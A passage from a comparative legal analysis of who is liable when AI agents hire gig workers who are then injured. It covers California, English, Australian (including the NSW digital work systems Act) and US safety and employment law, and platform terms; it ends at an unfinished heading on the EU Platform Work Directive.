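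A few weeks later the same court showed how much a hirer can do without becoming liable. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (Cuéllar, 2021), Qualcomm's employees shut off one electrical circuit for an inspection and told the contractor's president which others were still live. After they left, the president had a cover removed from a live circuit. Martin Sandoval, a parts specialist working with the contractor, touched the circuit with a metal tape measure and was burned over about a third of his body. A jury awarded more than $7 million and put 46 per cent of the fault on Qualcomm. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because Qualcomm had told the contractor about the hazard and had not contributed to the decision to expose it.

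Such claims can still reach trial. In *Degala v. John Stewart Company*, a case about a San Francisco housing project, a California appeals court found enough evidence of retained control for a jury to consider.

### English law

English law starts from a similar position. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) that a hirer is not vicariously liable for someone who is genuinely in business on their own account. The hirer can still be liable for its own carelessness.

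English law seems more favorable than California law to people injured after a careless choice of contractor. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a club hired an uninsured team to put on a pyrotechnic display, and an unpaid helper on the team was badly hurt. The Court of Appeal found the club liable because it had not taken reasonable care to choose competent people. In California, the helper's connection to the contractor might well have defeated the claim.

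Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, an occupier of land can expect people to guard against the ordinary risks of their own trade. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), the occupier was not liable for the deaths of two chimney sweeps from boiler fumes, partly because sweeps should understand that danger. This depends on the worker having a relevant trade, and someone who accepts a photography job on a phone may know nothing about the dangers of a loading bay.

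### Whether the reasons still hold for gig workers

The American reasons for protecting hirers apply quite well to Luis Gonzalez, but much less well to the photographer outside the bakery. Gonzalez advertised that his company specialised in hard-to-reach skylights and windows, chose his own method, and could have refused the job or charged more for it.

The photographer may have no relevant expertise. Taking a legible picture requires little skill, and an AI agent that chose the photographer for being nearby was not relying on any knowledge of road safety. But the photographer, unlike the AI agent, can see the van, and so is still the better judge of everyday hazards. This part of the rule therefore still applies, though less strongly.

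The argument about price is weaker still. A window-cleaning firm can include the cost of insurance in its quote, but someone who accepts a posted fee of a few dollars doesn't set the price, and few people would buy a policy for ten minutes' work. A worker who asks for more may get no work. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for the technology magazine WIRED, offered to work on RentAHuman for 5 dollars an hour and no AI agent contacted him.

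This argument may not persuade a California court. In *Gonzalez*, Groban accepted that financial pressure can make it hard to walk away from an unsafe job, but applied the rule anyway. Gonzalez's lack of insurance did not change the result. So an injured gig worker who argues only that they were poor, uninsured and unable to bargain will probably lose.

The argument from control is much better. In *Sandoval*, Justice Cuéllar explained that the court now bases the rule mainly on delegation, meaning that a hirer who hands over control of the work also hands over responsibility for safety. A principal whose AI agent decides the worker's route, position and timing has not handed over those decisions. The worker can accept everything the court has written about skilled contractors and still argue that the principal never delegated the decision that caused the injury.

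The court also left open whether a hirer can be liable for pressing a contractor to continue after the contractor has reported that the work is unsafe. AI agents can be persistent. The Decoder reports that when Rogers hesitated over a 110-dollar job delivering flowers, an agent called Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email. His hesitation was not about safety. But if an agent kept pressing a worker like this after the worker had reported a slippery roof, it could give a court reason to decide the question in the worker's favour.

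### When the worker may be an employee

A lawyer can use the same messages to argue that the worker was never an independent contractor. Most tests of employment status consider control over how someone works, among other factors.

| Test | Main use | What a court looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law control | Vicarious liability and many American statutes | The right to control how the work is done, along with skill, tools, method of payment and length of the relationship |
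| Economic reality | American federal law on minimum wages and overtime | Whether the person depends on the hirer for work or runs their own business |
| ABC | California law on wages and workers' compensation | Whether the hirer can prove that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind |
| British "worker" status | Minimum wage and paid holiday | Whether the person must do the work personally and the hirer is something other than their client or customer |

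In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court put Uber's drivers in a British legal category between employment and self-employment, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app, according to JURIST. France's highest court treated an Uber driver as an employee in 2020, but reached the opposite conclusion in July 2025 after Uber altered its app. An appeals court in Amsterdam rejected employment status for similar drivers in January 2026.

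These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the British drivers won the right to a minimum wage without becoming full employees, whereas the French and Dutch courts had to choose between employment and self-employment. The French reversal is the most relevant to AI agents because it followed a change in the software. Workers hired through the same marketplace could have different legal statuses if one AI agent posts a description and waits while another directs every step.

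On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new regulation that will take effect on 22 January 2027. It keeps the economic reality test and gives the most weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and the worker's place in an integrated operation can also count. The parties' actual practice matters more than what their contract allows.

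The regulation adopted in 2024 remains in place until January, but the Department has not been enforcing it. Its investigators returned to the older version of the economic reality test on 1 May 2025, according to Taft's *Agency Update*. Under the text of the 2024 regulation in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules, economic dependence is not judged by how much the person earns or whether they have other income. A low fee for a single job therefore does not by itself rule out employment.

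The new factors could point in different directions for a gig worker. Close instructions and a fixed fee that the worker cannot increase by working more cleverly suggest employment. Freedom to choose among jobs and platforms suggests contractor status. Fisher Phillips' *Department of Labor Says Certain Gig Workers Are Contractors* describes an earlier opinion in which the Department treated workers on one virtual marketplace as contractors, partly because they had this freedom and no mandatory training. Doing one short job for a stranger also suggests contractor status, because the worker has no lasting relationship with the hirer.

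The federal rule has limited relevance after an injury because it covers wages, family leave and some farm work, and leaves state law alone. State law usually determines who gets workers' compensation. California's ABC test, which requires the hirer to prove all three parts, is harder to satisfy than the federal rule. A company that hires someone who joined RentAHuman last week for extra money could fail on one part alone, because that person probably has no independent photography business. The statute has many exemptions, including one for some freelance photographers, for whom courts use a looser test.

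In the United States, being classed as an employee can leave an injured worker worse off than winning a negligence claim would, because an employee covered by workers' compensation normally cannot sue the employer for full damages. But a principal that never thought of itself as an employer will probably have no such insurance, and California then allows the employee to sue and presumes that the employer was negligent. In England, employees can sue for negligence in any case.

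It would be a mistake for a cautious principal to bar its AI agent from mentioning safety. Lockridge (2026) reports in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* that, under the new federal rule, requiring someone to comply with safety standards generally does not indicate employment, although further restrictions on how they work may. A warning such as "The floor near the back door is wet" also does not contribute to an injury in the sense of *Hooker*, because it gives the worker information and leaves them to decide what to do about it.

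### A broken ankle in a warehouse

Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, imagined a gig worker who breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI agent, and asked who the employer would be. Mixon is the managing attorney of a California appeals court, so suppose the warehouse is in California. A used-machinery dealer leases it and has told its AI agent to prepare a sales catalogue. The agent hires the worker to photograph a packing machine in row 6. Assume for now that the worker is an independent contractor.

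The agent sends a worker a bare request: "Please photograph the packing machine in row 6 from the front and both sides." The worker takes a shortcut behind the row, steps into an open drainage channel that anyone could have seen, and breaks an ankle.

The dealer is probably not liable. The agent asked for a result and left the worker to decide how to reach the machine, much as the housekeeper left Gonzalez to decide how to cross the roof. The dealer may have been careless to leave the channel uncovered, but in California the worker takes over responsibility for dangers they can see near the work. A court in another state might let a jury consider whether the dealer should have expected someone to step into the channel.

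Now the agent dictates the route: "Use the side door, walk behind row 6 and keep close to the wall." The route runs along the edge of the same channel, and the worker falls in.

There was no such instruction in *Gonzalez*. Here the dealer kept control of the worker's path and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury, so the retained-control exception should apply even though the channel was visible. The worker must still show that the instruction was careless. A court could find that it was if the agent had no information about that part of the building. The claim would be much weaker if the site manager had recommended the route as the safest one.

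The route must also have caused the fall. If the worker had reached the machine safely and then tripped over their own camera bag, the agent's directions would be irrelevant, like the housekeeper's remark about water. The worker may also recover only part of the loss, because they could have looked down. In *McKown* the jury assigned 55 per cent of the fault to the contractor.

**A hazard in the files.** In the last version, a wooden board covers the channel and looks like part of the floor. A maintenance report on the dealer's computer system describes the board as too rotten to hold a person's weight. The AI agent opened the report while looking for the machine's serial number, then sent the bare request without mentioning the board. The worker steps on the board and falls through.

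The worker has a strong claim here even without a dictated route. The dealer possesses the warehouse, the danger was hidden, and nobody warned the worker. Under *Kinsman*, it is enough that the dealer should have known about the board, and its own maintenance report is good evidence that it should have. The worker would probably win even if no AI agent had opened the file. A one-sentence warning in the job description could have protected the dealer, because a contractor who knows about a hazard becomes responsible for avoiding it.

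If the worker counts as an employee under the ABC test, the differences between the three versions mostly don't matter, because workers' compensation would normally cover the ankle injury whether the worker or the agent chose the route, and whether or not anyone had read the report.

### Whether an AI agent's reading counts as knowledge

Suppose instead that the dealer had no maintenance report. The building's owner emailed the warning about the board that morning, the AI agent processed the message, and no human at the dealer saw it before the accident. The dealer may argue that it had no chance to find out about the board. That argument depends partly on whether the law treats information an AI agent has processed as something its principal knows.

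If a human employee had read the email, the dealer would fairly clearly have had notice of what it said. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal generally has notice of facts that an agent in law knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. This would be true even if the warehouse clerk forgot to pass on the message. An AI agent is not an agent in law, so the rule does not apply directly, and courts do not appear to have settled whether to extend it.

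Encouraging companies to be vigilant is a good reason to reach the same result. Westbrook's *From Fidelity to Precarity* (2024), a history of agency law, describes how nineteenth-century American courts made railway companies pay for their employees' wrongs partly for this purpose. A company that lets software read its correspondence and send people into its buildings should have a similar incentive to ensure that warnings get through. Otherwise, it could improve its legal position by having no human read its correspondence.

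The argument against treating a company as knowing whatever its AI agent has "read" is that the word covers very different events. The agent may have permission to search a drive of 100,000 files but never open the one containing the warning. It may retrieve that file but pass only a few lines to the AI model. Or the model may receive the entire warning and produce a job description that leaves it out. It would be unreasonable to treat a company as knowing every line in every file its software could open. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge, and on that approach a warning that arrived after somebody had set up the agent might not count.

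A court can often avoid the problem by asking what the dealer should have known. The dealer chose to have an AI agent handle its mail, and it could have required the agent to pass safety warnings to a person or include them in the job description. If the warning reached the model in time and was relevant to the job, the court should usually treat the dealer as having had notice of it. If the warning was only in a file on a drive, the worker should have to show that a reasonable company would have checked the file before sending anyone in. A court may be able to tell from the agent's logs whether the warning reached the model.

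A principal's knowledge of a danger helps the worker less when the principal does not control the building. Suppose the AI agent works for a prospective buyer who wants photographs of the machine, and the warehouse owner has sent the agent the same warning. *Kinsman* does not apply, because the buyer neither owns nor possesses the warehouse, and under *Hooker* knowing about a danger is not enough for liability. If the agent only asked for the photographs, the worker might therefore have no claim against the buyer in California, even though the agent had the warning and said nothing. This is hard to defend, since the court's own reason for *Kinsman* is that nobody can take responsibility for a danger hidden from them. The worker would have a much stronger claim if the agent also chose the route, because the buyer would then have sent someone across a board after receiving a warning that it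 would break.

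## What workplace safety statutes ask of whoever hires

Under California negligence law, the prospective buyer whose AI agent kept quiet about the rotten board might owe the injured worker nothing. If the warehouse were in Sydney, a safety inspector could investigate the buyer, even though the worker was a contractor and someone else owned the building. Australian safety law protects almost anyone who works for a business.

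The national policy body Safe Work Australia publishes a model law on work health and safety (WHS). The model has no legal force of its own, but the federal government and every state and territory except Victoria have enacted versions of it with local changes. Victoria has its own statute. The section numbers below come from the *Model WHS Bill* (2025).

Suppose a printing company in Sydney uses an AI agent to arrange its deliveries. On a stormy afternoon, a customer wants a 25-kilogram box of catalogues delivered across the city within 45 minutes. The agent finds a self-employed courier with a motor scooter on a gig platform and offers 30 dollars. It sends the address, the deadline and a route, and no employee reads the messages.

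### Who owes the duty in Australia

The main duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", or PCBU. A PCBU can be a company or an individual, acting alone or with others, and need not aim to make a profit. Each partner in a partnership is a PCBU, but someone who is only a worker in the business or one of its directors is not. Here the PCBU is plainly the printing company rather than its AI agent.

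The definition of a worker is just as wide, covering anyone who carries out work in any capacity for a PCBU, including employees, contractors, subcontractors and volunteers. The courier therefore qualifies even if they own the scooter, choose their own hours and ride for six other businesses. The tests of employment status used for wages and workers' compensation don't affect whether someone is a worker under these statutes. A workplace includes any place a worker goes while at work, including a vehicle, so the scooter and the road are both workplaces for the courier.

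Under section 19, a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU) must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health and safety of workers while they are at work in its business. The duty covers workers the PCBU engages or causes to be engaged, and workers whose activities it influences or directs.

The printing company engages the courier if the two have a contract. If the platform's terms make the platform the contracting party, the company has probably still caused the courier to be engaged, because the job exists only at its request. If a delivery firm employs the courier, the company influences or directs the work through the AI agent's messages about the route and the deadline. The company will struggle to show that none of these descriptions fits.

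The printing company's best argument is that the courier was not at work in its business. A rider who brings lunch to its office is more naturally at work in the restaurant's business, or the platform's. But delivering catalogues to a customer is part of what the printing company sells. Even if the courier were outside the company's business, section 19 would still require the company to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people at risk.

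### What "reasonably practicable" means

The company must eliminate risks to the courier so far as is reasonably practicable and minimise the ones that remain, but it does not have to guarantee the courier's safety. Section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" as what the company was reasonably able to do at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including five that the section lists.

| What the company must weigh | In the courier's job |
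|---|---|
| How likely the hazard or risk is | A heavily loaded scooter on wet roads, with a rider in a hurry |
| How serious the harm might be | A broken bone or a death |
| What the company knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and how to reduce it | The order form gives the weight, and anyone can look up the forecast |
| Which precautions are available and suitable | A van, a lighter load, a later deadline |
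| What they cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Perhaps 15 dollars more for a van, and nothing for a later deadline if the customer doesn't mind |

The company considers cost only after it has assessed the risk and the ways of reducing it. The words "grossly disproportionate" make the test stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Suppose using the scooter adds a one in 50,000 chance of an injury worth 500,000 dollars, an expected loss of 10 dollars. Under the formula, the company would not be negligent for refusing to pay 15 dollars more for a van. Under section 18 it should probably pay, because 15 dollars is not grossly disproportionate to 10. The Act sets no ratio, and courts do not usually work through such figures, but a company that compares costs and benefits one for one is using the wrong test.

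A company that uses an AI agent may also be legally required to take more precautions. A clerk who books 40 couriers a day cannot easily check the weather on every route and ask every rider about their vehicle, but software can do both for a few cents. A company with such software will find it hard to argue that these precautions were too much trouble.

The phrase "ought reasonably to know" also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether a company knows what its AI agent has processed. If the courier reports that the scooter's brakes are poor and the AI agent ignores the message, the company can hardly claim that it had no means of knowing.

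### Duties that several parties share

Unlike Qualcomm in *Sandoval*, a hirer under the model Act cannot delegate responsibility for safety. Section 14 bars anyone from transferring a duty to another person, and section 16 allows several people to hold the same duty at once. Each must carry it out to the extent that they can influence and control the matter. If a contract purports to take away someone's influence, their duty still extends as far as it would have without the contract.

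A self-employed courier is also a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU), with a duty to look after their own safety. The courier controls the tyres, brakes and speed, while the printing company controls the weight of the box, the deadline and whether to ask for a van. The platform may have duties of its own. The printing company's duty stays the same even if the platform's terms make couriers solely responsible for safety.

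Parties that share a duty must consult one another and coordinate their activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. A PCBU must also consult workers who are directly affected by a safety matter. Under section 48, it must share the relevant information, give workers a reasonable chance to raise problems and contribute to the decision, take their views into account, and tell them the outcome.

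A few messages should be enough to consult a courier about a 45-minute delivery. The AI agent could give the weight and the forecast, then ask whether the courier can carry the box safely and how long they need. But if the AI agent has no authority to change the deadline or pay for a van, it cannot take the answer into account, and the exchange is not really consultation. The company must either give the agent that authority or send the courier's answer to an employee who has it.

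A PCBU that fails in its duty commits an offence even if the courier arrives safely. The offence is more serious if the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury. If the conduct was also reckless or grossly negligent, an individual can go to prison for up to ten years under the model text.

Directors and other senior officers have a personal duty of due diligence. They must take reasonable steps to understand the hazards of the business and to ensure that it has a process for receiving reports of danger and responding in time. A court can convict an officer whether or not it has convicted the company. A director who let an AI agent hire couriers for months, without arranging for anyone to see their complaints, would have a weak defence. That is a prediction from the wording of the legislation, since no Australian regulator appears to have prosecuted anyone over a job that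 an AI agent assigned.

### When a householder's AI agent hires the courier

Now suppose someone in Sydney is locked out and asks an AI agent to have their spare keys brought from their sister's house. The agent hires the same courier in the same storm and sets a tight deadline.

The householder is probably not a PCBU. Safe Work Australia's *What is a person conducting a business or undertaking* (2025) says a person is unlikely to be one if the activities are part of running a household or of ordinary daily life. The Act does not define "work", and *People under WHS Act*, guidance from the federal regulator Comcare, mentions a suggestion that the word excludes purely domestic, recreational or social activities. The householder therefore probably owes no duty under section 19, although the courier faces much the same danger as before.

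This exemption has limits. SafeWork NSW, the safety regulator in New South Wales, says a householder is a PCBU if they employ someone, such as a nanny, or run a business from home. An AI agent could make it easier for a householder to become a PCBU without noticing. If they let an agent buy and resell furniture every week, hiring a courier for each sale, the activity is continuous, organised and paid, and it begins to look like a business.

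The householder could owe a smaller duty at the front door. The doorstep is a workplace while the courier is there, and section 29 requires anyone at a workplace to take reasonable care not to endanger others. The householder might therefore have to shut the dog in. The duty probably does not cover the deadline, because the AI agent set it before the householder was at any workplace.

### The New South Wales Act on digital work systems

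New South Wales has amended its version of the model law to mention software explicitly. Sophie Cotsis, the state's minister for work health and safety, introduced the bill on 19 November 2025, and it passed on 12 February 2026 after amendments in both houses, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025). It received assent on 18 February.

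NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as passed by the lower house, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This definition covers both an AI agent that hires couriers and the marketplace where it finds them.

The bill adds two duties for a PCBU. A new paragraph in section 19 requires the business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The new section 21A applies the same standard to the allocation of work by a digital work system that the business uses. It also requires the business to consider whether that allocation creates a risk of unlawful discrimination or of excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics, or monitoring and surveillance. The upper house amended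 the bill further but kept the definition and both duties, as SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* confirms.

The printing company's AI agent could create all four. It might give one courier 14 deliveries in three hours, mark down anyone who arrives a minute late, require couriers to share their live location all afternoon, and unlawfully prefer couriers who look young in their profile pictures. The general duty in section 21A also covers a risk that is not on the list, such as a slippery road, if the way the AI agent allocates work exposes the courier to it.

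An AI agent clearly "allocates" work when it chooses a particular courier and sends them the job. It is less certain that it does so when it posts an open job and waits for somebody to apply. The law firm Holding Redlich advises that a PCBU remains responsible for safety risks even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work automatically, so the printing company may still be responsible when the platform's algorithm chooses the courier.

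Business groups objected that the definition was too broad, that union officials might see confidential data, and that the state was duplicating existing duties and departing from the national model. Parliament responded to the first objection by removing "software" from the definition, according to Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. This probably changes little, because a spreadsheet that sorts the day's deliveries still uses an algorithm.

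The confidentiality objection concerns union officials who hold a permit to enter workplaces when they suspect a breach of safety law. They can already inspect a relevant work system. The new Act will also let them require the business to give reasonable help to access and inspect a digital work system. They must give at least 48 hours' notice and follow guidelines that SafeWork NSW has to consult the public on. An AI agent is hard to inspect without such help, since the reasons for a job may be in prompts and logs that only the company can open.

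Cotsis answered the objections by saying that "managers are responsible for the human impact" if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm. McCabes' *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems* quotes her statement. But she described the bill as clarifying this responsibility, which partly concedes that the duty already existed. The Act departs from the national model, but it requires the minister to review the new provisions if the model law later covers substantially the same subject.

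The main duties were probably still not in force in early December 2026. As of June, SafeWork NSW had not issued the guidelines and planned three stages of consultation, ending with four to six weeks of public comment, according to its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* still described the changes as "impending" in late July. Since then, it appears that the government has not announced a start date and SafeWork NSW has not published final guidelines.

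There is also some disagreement about whether the duties must wait for the guidelines. Holding Redlich wrote that the government could start them earlier by proclamation. SafeWork NSW says everything still outstanding cannot start until at least a month after it publishes the guidelines. A business should therefore check for a proclamation rather than assume the duties haven't started because the guidelines are unpublished.

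The delay makes little difference to the courier in the storm, because the printing company already owes the courier the ordinary section 19 duty. Safe Work Australia advises businesses that this duty requires them to identify and control risks from the AI they use. Section 21A will mainly make it harder for a company to claim that it never thought about workloads or surveillance. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the state law society's journal, LSJ, predicts that compliance will depend partly on whether a business can explain how its digital allocation works in practice.

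Other states may eventually follow. A review of the model law, published on 19 October 2026, calls for a national AI strategy that would cover work allocation, among other risks, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, Australia's trade union federation. Such a strategy would not be binding, and unions and industry disagreed during the review about whether further safeguards were necessary.

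### Great Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places duties on employers. Section 2 covers an employer's duty to its employees. Section 3 covers its duty to people it does not employ, including contractors, for risks from the way it conducts its "undertaking".

The House of Lords' 1996 decision in *R v Associated Octel* shows how far section 3 can reach. Octel had hired a specialist firm to repair the lining of a tank at its chemical plant in Cheshire. One of the firm's employees was cleaning the inside of the tank with acetone when a light bulb broke and ignited the vapour, burning him badly. Octel argued that the repair was not part of its own undertaking because it did not control how the specialists worked.

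The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. Lord Hoffmann said that if having the work done is part of the employer's undertaking, the employer must take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that the contractor does it safely. Lack of control does not remove the duty, though it can limit what the employer can reasonably do, especially when the contractor knows more about the job.

If the printing company were in Manchester and had employees, the prosecution would have to show that the delivery was part of the company's undertaking. Hoffmann thought that the place of work would normally be very important and might be decisive, which helps the company because the courier is on a public road. But delivering orders is more central to a printing business than relining a tank is to a chemical business. A court would probably find a duty covering at least what the company itself decided, such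 as the weight, the vehicle and the deadline.

Section 40 would then require the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In Australia, the prosecution has to prove that doing more was reasonably practicable. This difference could matter a lot when an AI agent made the decision, because a company without usable logs may be unable to show which precautions its software evaluated.

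Section 3 might also not cover a company that has no employees. It applies to employers and, in some lines of work, to the self-employed, but under the Act only an individual can be self-employed. A company that has replaced all its staff with AI agents might be neither, although it would still have separate duties at any business premises it controlled. In Australia, a company needs only to conduct a business to be covered. Section 3 also doesn't cover a British householder who sends for spare keys, because they are neither an employer nor working for gain.

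### The United States

Employment status is again the main issue in American federal law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their employees' workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Employers must also follow detailed standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A self-employed courier is not an employee, so the printing company owes them no duty under this statute. If the company controlled the courier's work enough to make them an employee under the common-law test, it would owe them the full duty.

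OSHA can hold one company responsible for danger to another company's employees. Its 1999 directive on multi-employer worksites covers employers that create a hazard, expose their own employees to it, are responsible for correcting it, or control the worksite. Inspectors decide whether a company fits one of these descriptions and then whether it did enough. Building sites are the typical case, because a general contractor may supervise many firms whose employees work side by side.

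This policy would help a courier who works for a courier firm and falls through a broken platform at the printing company's loading dock. OSHA could cite the printing company for creating the hazard, even though it does not employ the courier. The policy is much less useful once the courier is on the road. The printing company does not control the streets, OSHA has no general standard for driving on them, and the broad duty to protect against recognised hazards covers only an employer's own employees. An AI agent's unsafe route or deadline would therefore usually fall outside the policy. The policy would also not protect a self-employed courier at the broken dock unless employees faced the same danger.

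Some states run their own safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one and can go further. In California, the ABC test can also make someone labelled a contractor an employee under state safety law. Federal regulations exempt people who employ someone in their own home for ordinary domestic tasks, so the locked-out householder has no duties under the federal statute in either case.

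### The same delivery in Sydney, Manchester and Chicago

The table assumes that the courier is self-employed and the printing company has employees. It covers only safety statutes, so any of these people might still be liable in negligence.

| Place | Printing company | Householder | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Must ensure the courier's safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and consult the courier | Probably no main duty; must take reasonable care if present when the courier arrives | Must look after their own safety and take care not to endanger others |
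| Manchester | Probably has a duty under section 3, if the delivery is part of its undertaking | No duty under section 3 | Has a duty to themselves and others if the work may endanger others, as riding in traffic can |
| Chicago | No federal duty | No federal duty | No federal duty |

Suppose the courier refuses the printing company's job because of the storm and complains to the safety authority. In Sydney, an inspector could ask to see how the AI agent sets deadlines and could order the company to change the method. A British inspector could do much the same if satisfied that deliveries were part of the company's undertaking. In Chicago, OSHA could cite the printing company over the deadline only if it concluded that the courier was really the company's employee.

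## What the platform owes

The printing company in Sydney found its courier through a gig platform, and the platform may be the only party an injured worker can name. Platforms usually respond that they run a venue, like a noticeboard, and that the hirer and the worker deal with each other. The opposing argument is that a platform has enough control to owe the worker some care if it decides who may post, holds the money and can take down any job. Both arguments are partly right, because a platform controls some risks almost completely and others not at all.

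### The terms of Mechanical Turk and Taskrabbit

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* is a clear example of the venue argument. In it, the company denied being a party to the jobs and disclaimed any control over their "quality, safety, or legality". Workers agreed that they were independent contractors and could not claim workers' compensation if they were injured. They also agreed to cover the company's losses from claims about tasks they had performed. If the company was liable anyway, it owed a worker no more than the fees it had earned on that person's tasks in the previous 12 months, so someone whose tasks had brought in 60 dollars in fees over that period could claim at most 60 dollars for an injury.

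In the same agreement, the company reserved the right to investigate any task and to remove any listing immediately, for any reason, though it had no control over the street where somebody took a photograph. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* also allowed it to block a transaction that it suspected of breaking the rules.

Under Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* (2024), the client and the worker contract with each other, and Taskrabbit denies that it supervises, directs or monitors the work. Workers promise to carry whatever insurance their business needs. Clients must check for themselves that the worker is qualified, and the two can use the platform's chat to discuss hazards at the site.

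The terms also let a client authorise another person to book a task. The client is then fully responsible for what that person does, and the worker may follow that person's instructions as if the client had given them. Taskrabbit presumably had relatives and assistants in mind, and an AI agent is not a person a client can appoint. But clients are also responsible for everything that happens under their account, even without their permission, so Taskrabbit can hold a client to a booking that an AI agent makes through the client's account.

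Taskrabbit does much more than list jobs. It may run identity and criminal background checks on workers, and it can suspend or close accounts. Its *Community Standards Policy* bars tasks that create an unreasonable risk to others, and the company asks users to report safety incidents so that it can investigate. Under its *Taskprotect Terms & Conditions* (2025), the company offers to help resolve some problems that arise during a job but denies that it is liable for its users or insures them.

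The background checks in these terms apply to workers, so they protect householders but not the handymen who visit them. RentAHuman has a similar bias, advising hirers on its home page to check a person's "profile verification" before choosing them. A worker about to visit a stranger's address has at least as much need to know who the stranger is.

### What a disclaimer can exclude

In the United Kingdom, section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. Section 13 extends this rule to terms that would remove the duty itself. Where the Act applies, a platform could not rely on a 60-dollar cap against a worker who proved that its negligence caused their broken leg.

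American law is more favorable to platforms. In California, a company cannot contract out of liability for fraud, intentional injury or gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care). Courts there often enforce a waiver of liability for ordinary negligence, but they may refuse if the public needs the service, as with medical treatment. Washington law, which governed the Mechanical Turk agreement, is broadly similar. A gig worker could argue that finding work is also a public need, though a court might reply that nobody has to use a particular app.

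A contract cannot remove a duty that a safety statute imposes. Section 272 of Australia's model WHS law voids any term that purports to exclude or limit a duty under the Act. California's Labor Code likewise prevents employers from contracting out of workers' compensation, so someone who turns out to be the platform's employee keeps the right to compensation whatever terms they accepted. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so the platform's terms don't bind a pedestrian whom a courier knocks down.

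Accurate descriptions of the platform's role deserve more weight than liability exclusions and caps. If Taskrabbit lets a worker decide how to mount a television, its denial of control is a good reason to conclude that it owes no duty over the choice of ladder. The denial deserves little weight if Taskrabbit assigned the ladder.

An arbitration clause moves a claim from court to an arbitrator but doesn't change what the platform owed. Mechanical Turk's terms sent most disputes with the company to individual arbitration, and Taskrabbit's do the same for American and Canadian users. These clauses may partly explain why there are few published rulings on injured gig workers.

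### American rulings on platforms

Rover, a website where pet owners find sitters, has used the venue argument successfully. In an opinion published by Washington Courts, a state appeals court held that Rover's sitters were not "workers" under the state's workers' compensation statute, because they were not working under an independent contract with Rover. In a California case available on FindLaw, a federal court decided that a sitter was an independent contractor. She chose her services, prices, methods and bookings, and the judge thought Rover was more like an online marketplace than like other gig companies.

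RentAHuman could make much the same argument about a photographer who sets an hourly rate in their profile. The argument is weaker when an AI agent posts a fixed price and detailed instructions, but then the hirer has most of the control. A worker who sues the platform may therefore do better to base the claim on something the platform itself did or failed to do than on employment status.

One possible claim against a platform is that it let a dangerous person hire its workers. American courts start from the rule that nobody has to protect another person from a third party's crime, unless they have a special relationship with that person or made the danger worse. In *Drammeh v. Uber*, the family of Cherno Ceesay sued after two passengers using an account in a false name killed him while he was driving for Uber near Seattle in December 2020. A trial judge ruled for Uber, but the Ninth Circuit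 revived the claim in 2024, on the basis that Uber could have a duty under Washington law to take reasonable care to protect its drivers from such attacks.

A California appeals court, by contrast, held in *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber* (2022) that Uber had no duty to protect women waiting for rides from men who posed as its drivers and attacked them. The two courts applied different states' laws, but the facts also explain much of the difference. Ceesay's killers were customers whom Uber had sent to him, while the impostors had not come through the app.

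A worker who visits a hirer's address is in a position more like Ceesay's, because the platform gave the hirer an account and a way to reach the worker. RentAHuman has a better defence than Uber if the worker picked the job from a public list, since Uber decides which passenger to offer a driver and limits what the driver learns about that passenger.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms a further defence. It prevents American courts from treating a website as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. A claim that RentAHuman should have deleted the words "stand directly opposite" would probably fail for this reason, whether a clerk or the directory company's AI agent wrote them.

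Section 230 does not necessarily protect a platform that knew of a danger, but a worker who sues must still establish that the platform owed a duty. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men had used a networking site for models to lure women to fake auditions, where they assaulted them. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that the site's owner knew about the men and failed to warn its users. The trial court later dismissed the case because it found that the owner had no duty to warn.

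Platforms can also create a duty by taking on a safety task. American courts can hold someone liable for performing a protective service carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the injured person relied on the service. Suppose a Taskrabbit worker reports that a client's balcony is rotten. The company investigates, confirms the report, and then lets the client book another worker for the same balcony. If the second worker is injured, they would have a much stronger claim than if nobody had reported anything.

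This rule might encourage a cautious platform to investigate nothing. Section 230 reduces that incentive somewhat by protecting websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. A legislature can also make some checks compulsory, as the European Union has done for certain platforms.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

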